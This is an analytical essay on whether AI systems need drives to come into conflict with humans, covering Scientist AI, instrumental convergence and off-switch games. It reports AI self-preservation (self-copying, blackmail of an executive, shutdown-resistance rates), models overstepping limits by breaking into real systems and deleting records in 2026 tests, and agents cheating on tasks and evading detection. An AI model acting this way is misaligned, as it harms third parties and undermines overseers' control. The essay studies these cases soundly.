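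Nobody can list every possible theory, so in practice neural networks have to estimate both the weights and the average. The world model can generate any number of imaginary cases to train the inference machine. Bengio and his co-authors compare this to the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing it well takes a large network. A program can use the rules to generate practice games and become better than the human players it might otherwise have copied.

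The design also separates what people write from what is true. An ordinary text predictor trained on the sentence "I would do anything to stay alive" learns to continue in the same voice. Scientist AI would instead record that a particular person wrote the sentence, then try to explain why. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) hope this will let the system learn about human goals without adopting them.

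### How the design tries to prevent goals

The main safeguard is that training ignores how the system's answers affect the world. A forecast that a bank will fail can start the panic that ruins it. If engineers rewarded forecasts that came true, the system might learn to cause the events it predicts. Bengio and colleagues therefore require "consequence-invariant" training, in which the system learns only from a fixed collection of data. The rule also bars engineers from choosing between two versions of the system by how accurate each was after release. The safeguard fits Butlin's view that a system acquires goals by learning from the effects of its outputs.

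A forecast about the bank could also make itself true. If customers will panic when they read a gloomy forecast and stay calm when they read a cheerful one, whichever forecast is published will be correct, and the system could steer events by picking one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the 2026 paper, separate code makes the choice, using rules that people can inspect. It might, for instance, pick the safer forecast.

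The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next. Because shorter theories get more weight, a theory that needs 10 extra bits to include a hidden agenda starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of the same theory without it.

Finally, a guardrail withholds any answer if releasing it would raise the estimated risk of some specified harm too much. This check depends on consequences, but it follows a rule that people wrote and can read.

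### A bound on dangerous systems

Real training stops before the network's probabilities are exactly right, and the remaining errors might be dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible networks into groups with similar training error and prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous network ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

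They expect R to be tiny because a serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, Scientist AI checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to gradually harm 100 users, Scientist AI might have to misjudge 100 replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If one network in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

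They offer this number only as an illustration. It assumes that errors are independent, which their theorem does not. That assumption is very doubtful, because a network that underestimated slow harms in general might make most of the 10,000 errors through that one fault. They acknowledge that dangerous networks could be much more common if the dangerous errors match ways in which networks commonly vary with little loss of accuracy. They also say that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, and that testing could show that R is large but could not by itself prove that it is small. The theorem is useful mainly because it identifies what engineers would have to establish.

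### Doubts about the design

A goal could also arise inside the network. Gwern argues that any intelligent tool will contain processes for searching and planning, and that dangerous subgoals might be useful to these processes. He took this worry more seriously after seeing GPT-3, an early language model, imitate agents although it had been trained only to predict text. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would have to show up in the system's explanations or produce a coordinated set of errors, which training penalises.

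This reply relies on the explanations being honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a true answer as one that matches the world and an honest answer as one that matches what the answerer believes most likely. Developers can reward true answers when they know the truth, but they can't directly observe a network's beliefs. The paper argues that rewarding true answers may still produce an agent that is dishonest in situations unlike its training. Scientist AI is not meant to be an agent, but its developers could hardly assume that while checking whether it had become one. Bengio and his co-authors say they have only partly solved this problem, because a network might have beliefs that it cannot express in words.

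Even if Scientist AI had no goals, someone could easily build an agent out of it. A short program could query it for what an agent pursuing some goal would do next, carry out the answer, feed back the result and repeat. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges this and suggests using a second copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail, along with laws and treaties. A machine as a whole can therefore pursue a goal even if it contains a part that reasons well and wants nothing.

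### How far the work had come

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will help pay for an office in Berlin and computing in Canada.

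The technical paper of July 2026 lists requirements for preparing the training data but gives no finished method, and it leaves testing of its main assumptions to future work. Be Giant's admiring article *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, which would at first check the actions of other companies' AI systems. Scientist AI is a detailed proposal for a reasoner without goals, but it is not yet evidence that such a reasoner can compete with the agents people already use.

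### What agents do without a task

Those agents normally have a task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested what they do without one. He ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each. Each run had ten cycles, and the model's final message in one cycle became its input in the next. The models could store notes and message a human operator, who replied briefly, but they could not otherwise act on the outside world.

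All 18 runs produced sustained activity, which Szeider sorted into three patterns. The table shows how many of each model's runs fell into each.

| Model | Carried out a project | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

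In one run, o3 read up on ant colonies and devised a route-finding method in which simulated ants leave a warning scent on bad paths. It wrote a test program that it had no way to run, then worked through the code by hand and found four mistakes. In another run, Gemini predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its own notes instead and described "a strong internal pull" to do so.

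Nobody had told o3 to study ants, but its doing so is not clear evidence of a drive, because the instructions required activity. Each model was told "You have no external task and can do what you want", but also that it was an agent designed for continuous exploration and "must proactively choose what to explore". The program also restarted the model after every message, so a model that disobeyed its instructions and did nothing would have been restarted anyway.

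The loop does not explain why GPT-5 took up projects while Claude Opus philosophised, because both had the same instructions. Szeider thinks the patterns probably come from the text the models learned from and other biases of their design, and he does not claim that the models are self-aware. The differences may still be preferences in the weak sense of dispositions to act. The agreement between runs is less impressive than it looks, because Szeider used settings that make a model likely to repeat itself. He kept the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses words, low, at between 0 and 0.2.

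Gemini's report of an internal pull is weak evidence too. Szeider had the six models rate the experience shown in each run on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (a full human level). The same run could score anywhere from 1 to 9, depending on which model rated it.

The loop and habits learned from text are enough to explain these results without supposing a drive. A better test would leave out the request to explore and give the model a way to stop. If it still started projects, and returned to them after someone interrupted it with other work, the case for a drive would be much stronger. No model in Szeider's study asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session. That is mildly reassuring, but the models dated from 2025 and had very few ways to act.

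### Idle until someone asks

If a better test found that models do nothing unless asked, it would show only that they do not start things unprompted. This would not prove the no-drive argument, because the models might still have goals once they are at work. A chess engine, for example, sits idle until its opponent moves, then plays to win.

The reverse is possible too. A screensaver is active all night and pursues nothing.

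The no-drive argument requires AI systems to lack goals, but current agents often have a goal because someone has given them a task. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes 2026 incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. Those agents did not need a drive to start working, because they had been given tasks. He adds that some agents coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

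Researchers can test whether a system has a goal by giving it a task, blocking the obvious way of doing it and seeing whether the system looks for another. A system that keeps finding new ways to reach the same result has a goal in the sense that matters for conflict, even if it would have done nothing without the task.

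## From having a goal to coming into conflict

A machine can have a goal without a drive like hunger, so the no-drive argument now depends heavily on its fourth premise, that conflict needs such a drive. Defenders of this premise say that humans fight because evolution gave them a taste for winning, and that machines have no such history. Opponents reply that a machine whose only goal is to finish its work could still get in people's way.

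### Why intelligence brings no wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, argues that stories about machines seizing power confuse intelligence with motivation. Human intelligence came from natural selection, a competitive process, so in our brains reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and accumulating resources. Pinker thinks it is a mistake to assume that all intelligence comes with such goals because human intelligence does.

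In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. Among intelligent animals, they point to Asian elephants, whose females live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy while the males fight over mates, and to orangutans, which mostly live alone and whose females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence, and that AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they didn't have to evolve.

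This is a good argument against the idea that a machine would want power just because it was intelligent. Bostrom would agree, since his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. But an AI might pick up something like human wishes from its training text, because evolved creatures wrote it. Tools can also turn the AI's words into actions.

Pinker adds that a machine seeking power would be helpless unless people gave it control of factories and infrastructure. That point is less reassuring now that companies routinely give AI agents access to the internet and to working software.

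### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI systems undergo natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants survive and reproduce more than others. AI systems differ from one another, new ones build on old ones, and some succeed in the market while others are dropped. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects it to make AI systems selfish too.

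Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. Most breeds are meek because breeders rarely let a dog that attacks people have puppies. Selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. AI developers do choose which systems to copy, change or abandon, so Boudry and Friederich think AI resembles a domesticated species. They add that domesticated species can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs, and an army could select the deadliest machine.

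Hendrycks answers that competition will take the choice away from developers. He expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents are most effective, and he expects these to be deceptive and power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish dangerous airlines. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am that contributed to its bankruptcy.

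They accept that AI is harder to regulate than aviation. It has many more uses, so regulators cannot easily list the ways it might fail, and engineers do not fully understand how it works inside. But people can shape behavior without understanding the mechanism behind it, as breeders did when they produced docile animals long before anyone knew about genes.

But breeders get the traits they select for, and AI developers select systems that finish tasks. Human selection could therefore produce a machine that is not at all selfish but is as persistent as the OpenAI agents that kept looking for ways to cheat on impossible tasks.

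A clever machine might also work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but a machine that only wanted to make paperclips could have a reason to hide its goal too.

The two philosophers agree with Hendrycks about one scenario. If AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without human control and competing for computing power, blind selection could make them selfish and dangerous. In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language version of the paper, Boudry (2025) writes that thousands of years of breeding have not removed the self-preservation instinct from dogs, sheep or pigs. If machines ever acquired such an instinct, developers might find it just as hard to remove.

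### Instrumental convergence

Boudry and Friederich leave aside another argument for expecting conflict, which does not depend on evolution or selfishness. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed this argument, known as instrumental convergence. According to Bostrom, agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because these help with almost any final goal. He lists staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

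A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would calculate more of them if it stayed switched on, if nobody gave it another goal, and if it had more computers. People might be a problem for it, even if it didn't dislike them, because they can switch it off or because they own computers and electricity that it could use.

Omohundro called these tendencies "basic drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests that the machine feels an urge. Hardly anyone has an urge to fill in a tax return, but people do it because not doing it would disrupt their other plans. A machine might stop people from using its off switch for the same reason.

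Modest goals do not necessarily remove the problem. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could recount them, test them, and acquire better testing equipment, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. It would stop only if checking had some downside or if it had something better to do.

Some items on Bostrom's list are less secure than others. He notes that software able to copy itself might place little value on the survival of any one copy, and that an agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further and argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

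### When disabling an off switch pays

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the argument for self-preservation by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 1 to a machine and failing is worth 0. If the machine leaves its off switch alone, there is a 0.7 chance that it will finish before anyone presses the switch. Disabling the switch takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.05 but makes finishing certain, so it raises the expected value from 0.7 to 0.95.

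| | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with the task as its goal | 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |
| Machine with no goal | 0 | −0.05 |
| Machine that gets no credit for the task if it tampers | 0.70 | −0.05 |

The machine with a goal does better by disabling the switch, even though its survival isn't part of the calculation. It would do so whenever the chance of someone switching it off was above 5%. For the machine with no goal, disabling the switch is wasted effort. So the no-drive argument is right about a machine that has no goal, but giving it an ordinary task is enough to change the result.

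Russell put a version of this to LeCun and Zador in a 2019 exchange, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his version, the robot loses nothing by disabling the person who might switch it off, so even a tiny chance of being switched off is reason enough to do so. He stressed that nobody had to give the robot hatred or a survival instinct.

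LeCun replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself. He said that only very foolish engineers would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, and compared this to building a car without brakes. Zador conceded that attacking people was a possible solution to the robot's problem but called it an unnatural one, like solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638. He argued that people would retaliate and that there would usually be easier ways to get coffee.

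The third row of the table shows a safeguard of the kind LeCun had in mind. Boudry proposes something similar in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, an essay also published on Human Progress. He would give machines goals that apply only while they are running, and a rule that resisting shutdown reduces their reward to zero. With that rule, the machine in the example leaves the switch alone.

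But someone has to specify what counts as tampering. A machine could stay on without touching the switch by talking its operator out of pressing it. Training a system with a rule about rewards also does not guarantee that the system will be motivated to follow the rule. Russell's own example was Facebook, which set its software to maximise clicks and later had to change the objective. LeCun had mentioned this change to show that people can correct a bad objective, and Russell used it to show that competent engineers choose bad ones.

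Bengio, who moderated the exchange, thought the disagreement was mainly about whether people can specify what they want well enough. He guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, and that Russell would not.

### A machine with a reason to leave the switch alone

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a goal that would give a machine a reason to keep its off switch working. Their robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

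Suppose the robot estimates a 0.6 chance that an action would be worth +10 to her and a 0.4 chance that it would be worth −10. Switching itself off is worth 0. If she knows which value is correct, she will allow a good action and stop a bad one.

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Letting her decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot expects to gain 4 by leaving the switch alone, because if she pressed it, the robot would learn that the action was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, a robot of this kind never loses by deferring to a rational person, and that it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. A machine's goal can therefore give it a reason to accept being switched off.

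The result depends on the person's judgement. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, letting her decide is worth 6 − 10*q*, and the robot should act at once when *q* is above 0.4. The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the lower the error rate at which it will bypass her. If it is 99% sure, acting at once is worth 9.8 and letting her decide is worth 9.9 − 10*q*, so a 2% error rate is enough. We may want this in some cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that was wrongly confident would also bypass an adult.

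Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assumed that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an AI helps a user delete files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which one its code was written for.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
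|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new system | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the AI always asks, her best policy is to refuse when she has the old system and agree when she has the new one, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The two of them do better if the AI runs code for the old system without asking, since little can go wrong, and asks only about code for the new one. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So an AI that completely shares a rational person's goal can still have reason to act without her permission.

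Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning, or might doubt that it would learn what people really prefer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) raises the possibility that a machine could disable its off switch, get the same information from another source, and only then decide what to do. It concludes that the case for expecting resistance applies to a machine that treats its goal as settled and human intervention as mere interference. Russell complained in 2019 that engineers normally build machines to pursue a fixed objective.

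### How widely the argument applies

The examples so far use goals that someone picked by hand. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) considers all the goals a machine might have. It describes the world as a set of states with possible moves between them, and a goal as a reward function, which gives every state a number. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the machine down, keeping options open is the best policy for most reward functions.

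A simple case shows why. A machine stands at a junction where the left path leads to one final state and the right path leads to a choice between two. If we give the three final states random rewards, each is equally likely to have the highest, so the best one is on the right two times out of three. Being switched off is like taking the left path because it leads to a single outcome, while staying on keeps many outcomes possible.

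Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a machine with one available outcome gets 1/2 on average, and a machine that can choose the better of two gets 2/3. The second machine has more power in this sense, which does not imply any desire to control people.

The theorem concerns how many reward functions favour keeping options open. This is different from how likely a real machine is to have one of them, because developers do not choose goals at random. The theorem is also about optimal policies, meaning the best possible behaviour for a given reward, and trained systems may fall well short of that or pursue something other than the reward. Turner later emphasized on his website, TurnTrout, that instrumental convergence depends on assumptions about how an AI chooses its plans.

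Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are chosen at random. He finds that rationality biases Sia towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its desires. Sia is also somewhat biased towards choices that give it more choices later, but these tend to leave more to chance. In comments on a draft, Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a given case. Staying switched on may be such a case, since it keeps options open but makes the future less predictable.

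In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he concludes that the claim may not predict much, because we often cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more about agents that have a good chance of getting nearly absolute power.

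### From useful to worth pursuing

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on this subject often run together:

1. Power would help many agents achieve their goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may refuse to pursue one at the expense of the others. The third claim therefore needs an argument that machines would care very little about what happened to people, and Thorstad thinks nobody has provided a good one.

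Developers might give a machine the wrong goal by accident, but Thorstad doubts the mistake would be large enough to cause harm. A machine that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood the instruction better than the literal-minded machines in the thought experiments would. The answer is weaker evidence about what a system would do during a long task, since Slama and colleagues found that models' stated preferences often had little effect on their work.

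Thorstad's argument also helps show that Hinton and Mitchell disagree less than they seem to in Quanta Magazine, where each told a journalist whether an agent with a task would try to survive. The person in Mitchell's example, sent to fetch coffee, faces little risk of anyone stopping her, would suffer serious consequences for attacking someone, and values many things more than coffee. In the off-switch calculation, these facts would reduce what an agent gains by resisting and increase what it loses. Hinton is right that a goal gives an agent *some* reason to survive, and Mitchell is right that for people this reason is usually too weak to matter. Whether it is weak for machines depends on what else they care about. Mitchell thinks the idea of a single-minded machine better describes the large corporation, which pursues profit whatever the damage.

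### Shutdown and replacement tests

In July 2025, Hinton told an audience in London about a chatbot that copied itself onto another server after learning that researchers were going to replace it. He took this to show that it did not want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine consulted transcripts of a test of this kind by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The researchers had told the chatbot that its goal was to advance renewable energy and that "Nothing else matters". They had also given it a company email according to which its operators had dropped the renewable energy goal and would therefore switch it off. Hinton told the magazine that his source was actually a paragraph in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.

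The Apollo test is evidence for instrumental convergence, which predicts that a machine with a goal will avoid being replaced when replacement would defeat the goal. It is not evidence of a survival instinct, because the prompt supplied the goal. A more serious weakness is that the chatbot was instructed that nothing else mattered, which excluded all the other considerations that stop Thorstad from robbing banks. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents with ordinary instructions. Researchers could learn more by running the same scenario without a goal, then with a goal but without that instruction, and comparing how often the chatbot resists replacement.

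Another test placed Claude in a fictional company as an agent that handled email. When an executive planned to replace it, Claude threatened to reveal his extramarital affair unless he changed his mind. In his Human Progress essay, Boudry calls this role-play. He argues that the scenario contained so many hints that blackmail was the obvious way to continue the story, and that it presented the replacement almost as the execution of a friend.

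Other tests measured how often models resisted shutdown. EA Crux Project's *Instrumental Convergence*, a summary of research, gives rates of 79% for OpenAI's o3 and over 90% for xAI's Grok 4. Such rates depend on the set-up as well as the model. A commenter on the Human Progress newsletter objected that models that resist in one set-up comply perfectly in another with different wording, which would not happen if they had a stable drive. Someone who replied agreed that models have no stable drive to preserve themselves but argued that they don't need one.

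The reply seems right about conflict, because an agent playing a blackmailer can still send a real email. Mitchell and Boudry both doubt that models want to survive, but they still warn against giving them access to bank accounts.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Evidence from outside such scenarios came in 2026, when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents, covering seven test runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of work each. In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

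| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Kept insisting that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data from a real company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
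| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Decided that the internet was a replica, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first disclosed three of these incidents in July. At the time, Anthropic thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm.

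Anthropic tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 responded better to hints that nobody had authorised the attack, and went ahead much less often when it saw them.

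Researchers at Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models caused harm only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. That was true this time, so it is hard to know what they would do to real systems.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked together or tried to hide what they were doing. This is the company's account of its own products, and it has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, access to investigate. The tests were also unusual because the models' task was to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

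Still, the incidents are strong evidence against the premise that conflict requires a drive. An assigned task was enough to make the models harm organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. But the incidents fall far short of what Thorstad's third claim describes, because none of the models was trying to gain lasting power over anyone.

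## Whether a reasoner without feeling can decide

An AI agent that has been given a goal must still decide many things, such as what to try first, what to ignore and when to stop. Some scientists and philosophers think nobody can decide such things well by reasoning alone, because deciding well also depends on feeling. If they are right, giving a goal to a pure reasoner would not make it a competent agent, and any machine that decides well must have feelings or something that serves the same function.

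### Damasio's patient Elliot

In *Descartes' Error*, the neurologist Antonio Damasio (1994) recalls being told early in life that sound decisions come from a cool head. He believed this but changed his mind after meeting a patient he called Elliot.

Elliot, a successful professional in his thirties, lost parts of both frontal lobes to a brain tumour, according to Psychiatric Times' *Antonio Damasio’s Descartes’ Error*. Time's *Glimpses of the Mind* describes a man who still seemed rational and had a wry sense of humour after surgeons removed the tumour. But he had trouble keeping appointments and making decisions, and he lost much of his savings on bad investments. None of this seemed to bother him. SuperSummary's study guide to *Descartes' Error* adds that he scored above average on intelligence tests and that his first two marriages ended in divorce.

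Damasio saw the same pattern in other patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region on the lower and inner side of the frontal lobes. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) reports that their logic, language, memory and attention were normal. They could still use their social knowledge in the laboratory, but outside it they planned their days badly and chose unsuitable friends and partners. They had also lost much of their ability to feel and express emotion in situations that would once have moved them, and Damasio inferred that this loss explained their bad decisions.

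The inference is not secure, because these patients lost brain tissue as well as feeling, and that tissue may have several functions. Elliot was also not a pure reasoner of the kind Hume's theory describes. He still had motives, since he went on marrying and investing, but he chose badly among the options they led him to consider.

### Signals from the body

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). Suppose a man once lent money to a cousin who never repaid it, and the cousin now asks for another loan. According to the hypothesis:

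1. The ventromedial cortex has stored a link between this kind of situation and the emotion that came with it last time.
2. The new request activates the link. His stomach may tighten, which Damasio calls the "body loop". Or his brain may skip the body and produce the pattern that a tight stomach would have caused, which he calls the "as if body loop".
3. This pattern marks the loan as a bad option. If he is conscious of it, he has a gut feeling. If he isn't, it still biases his thinking.
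4. He reasons about whichever options remain.

In Damasio's theory, feeling assists reasoning rather than replaces it. Without markers, he writes, the options become "virtually equalized", and a person has to work through the drawbacks and benefits of every one. He expects such a person to be slow and to make mistakes, but he also counts random and impulsive choices as a related pattern. Because the theory allows for both indecision and rashness, it is hard to refute by observing how patients live, so his group needed a laboratory test.

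### The Iowa Gambling Task

In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws cards from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The player tries to win as much as possible and does not know that the game ends after 100 cards.

| Decks | Gain per card | Penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bad decks | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
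| Two good decks | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, while patients with ventromedial damage kept going back to the bad ones. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating and so indicates emotional arousal. Healthy players came to show a stronger response in the five seconds before drawing from a bad deck. The patients showed no such response.

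In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues used the game to test whether feeling comes before knowledge. They paused it after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask players what they knew. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by around card 50 and could explain the game by around card 80. The researchers reported that the skin responses and the preference for good decks began before the hunches, and concluded that "nonconscious biases guide behavior before conscious knowledge does".

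They also found that some healthy players played well without ever working out the game, while several patients worked it out and still chose badly. This matters more for a machine than the timing does, because it suggests that reaching a correct conclusion is not enough to make a good choice.

### What the players knew

The psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that the experimenters' questions had been too vague. The experimenters had asked players to say all they knew about the game and how they felt about it, and someone with a tentative idea might not mention it. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), they gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck, estimated its average result, and named the deck they would pick if they had to stick to one.

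The original questions gave much the same results as in 1997. With the new questions, most players could name one of the two decks with the best results so far, from the first interruption at card 20 onward. Nearly everyone who was choosing well could also justify their choices with figures. Players knew the best strategy more reliably than they followed it, perhaps because they were still trying out the other decks.

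Early in the game, the $100 decks were often the "best so far", because the large penalties come late. Maia and McClelland (2005) therefore checked when their players realised that the $50 decks were better, and found that at least 80% knew this by card 50. They point out that the 1997 experiment had no statistically significant evidence of stronger skin responses to the bad decks before that card, so the responses could have resulted from knowing which decks were bad. Maia and McClelland did not record skin responses, so they could not show whether the knowledge or the responses came first in their own players.

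The skin responses may not track which decks are bad. Maia and McClelland describe an experiment by Tomb and colleagues, who changed the game so that the good decks had the more variable results. Players then showed stronger responses before drawing from the good decks, which they still preferred. Damasio's group answered that the response could reflect a positive feeling in one game and a negative one in the other. But a player cannot use a signal that rises for both good and bad options to choose between them, and the group had no second bodily measure that distinguished them.

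In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) reply that their hypothesis concerns the presence of an emotional signal, whether or not the player also has conscious knowledge. They ask why, if knowledge produces the skin responses, patients who understood the game didn't have them. Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients' brain damage could have cut the connections from knowledge to both behaviour and the skin. That is possible, but their explanation still requires something to connect what a person knows to what the person does.

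### Trouble reversing a preference

Damasio's group had described the patients as blind to the future, drawn by an immediate $100 and unable to take account of later losses. Maia and McClelland object that the game has no such delay, because a card's gain and its penalty arrive together. Averaged over a whole deck, a card is worth $25 in a good deck and −$25 in a bad one, so even a player who cared only about the next card should choose the good decks.

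The neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found a better explanation in the order of the cards. One of the bad decks pays $100 nine times in a row before its first penalty, a loss of $1,250, so players come to like it and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage* (Fellows and Farah, 2005) concludes that difficulty in reversing a learned preference largely explains these patients' failure at the original game.

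Simpler tests show the same difficulty. In one, by Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes learned to touch one pattern on a screen for a point and to leave another alone. When the experimenters switched which pattern earned the point, the patients could say that the rule had changed but kept responding as before. Patients who did worse at such reversals tended to have more trouble in daily life.

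Bechara and colleagues reply that reversing a preference requires a signal to stop, and that this signal is a somatic marker. Maia and McClelland think the signal more likely takes a direct route. The ventromedial cortex connects straight to the striatum, a deeper region that helps select actions, and damage to the parts of the striatum that receive these connections also impairs reversal. Sending the signal through the body and back would be slower and add noise.

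Maia and McClelland claim only to have shown that the evidence does not require the somatic marker hypothesis, not to have refuted it. They seem to be right about the body's role. But the patients could state the right answer and then act on the wrong one, which is still a difficulty for the view that good reasoning is enough for good decisions.

### Dennett's robots

Markers were also supposed to save people from considering everything, a difficulty AI researchers met when they tried to build machines that planned by logic. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates this difficulty with a story about three robots.

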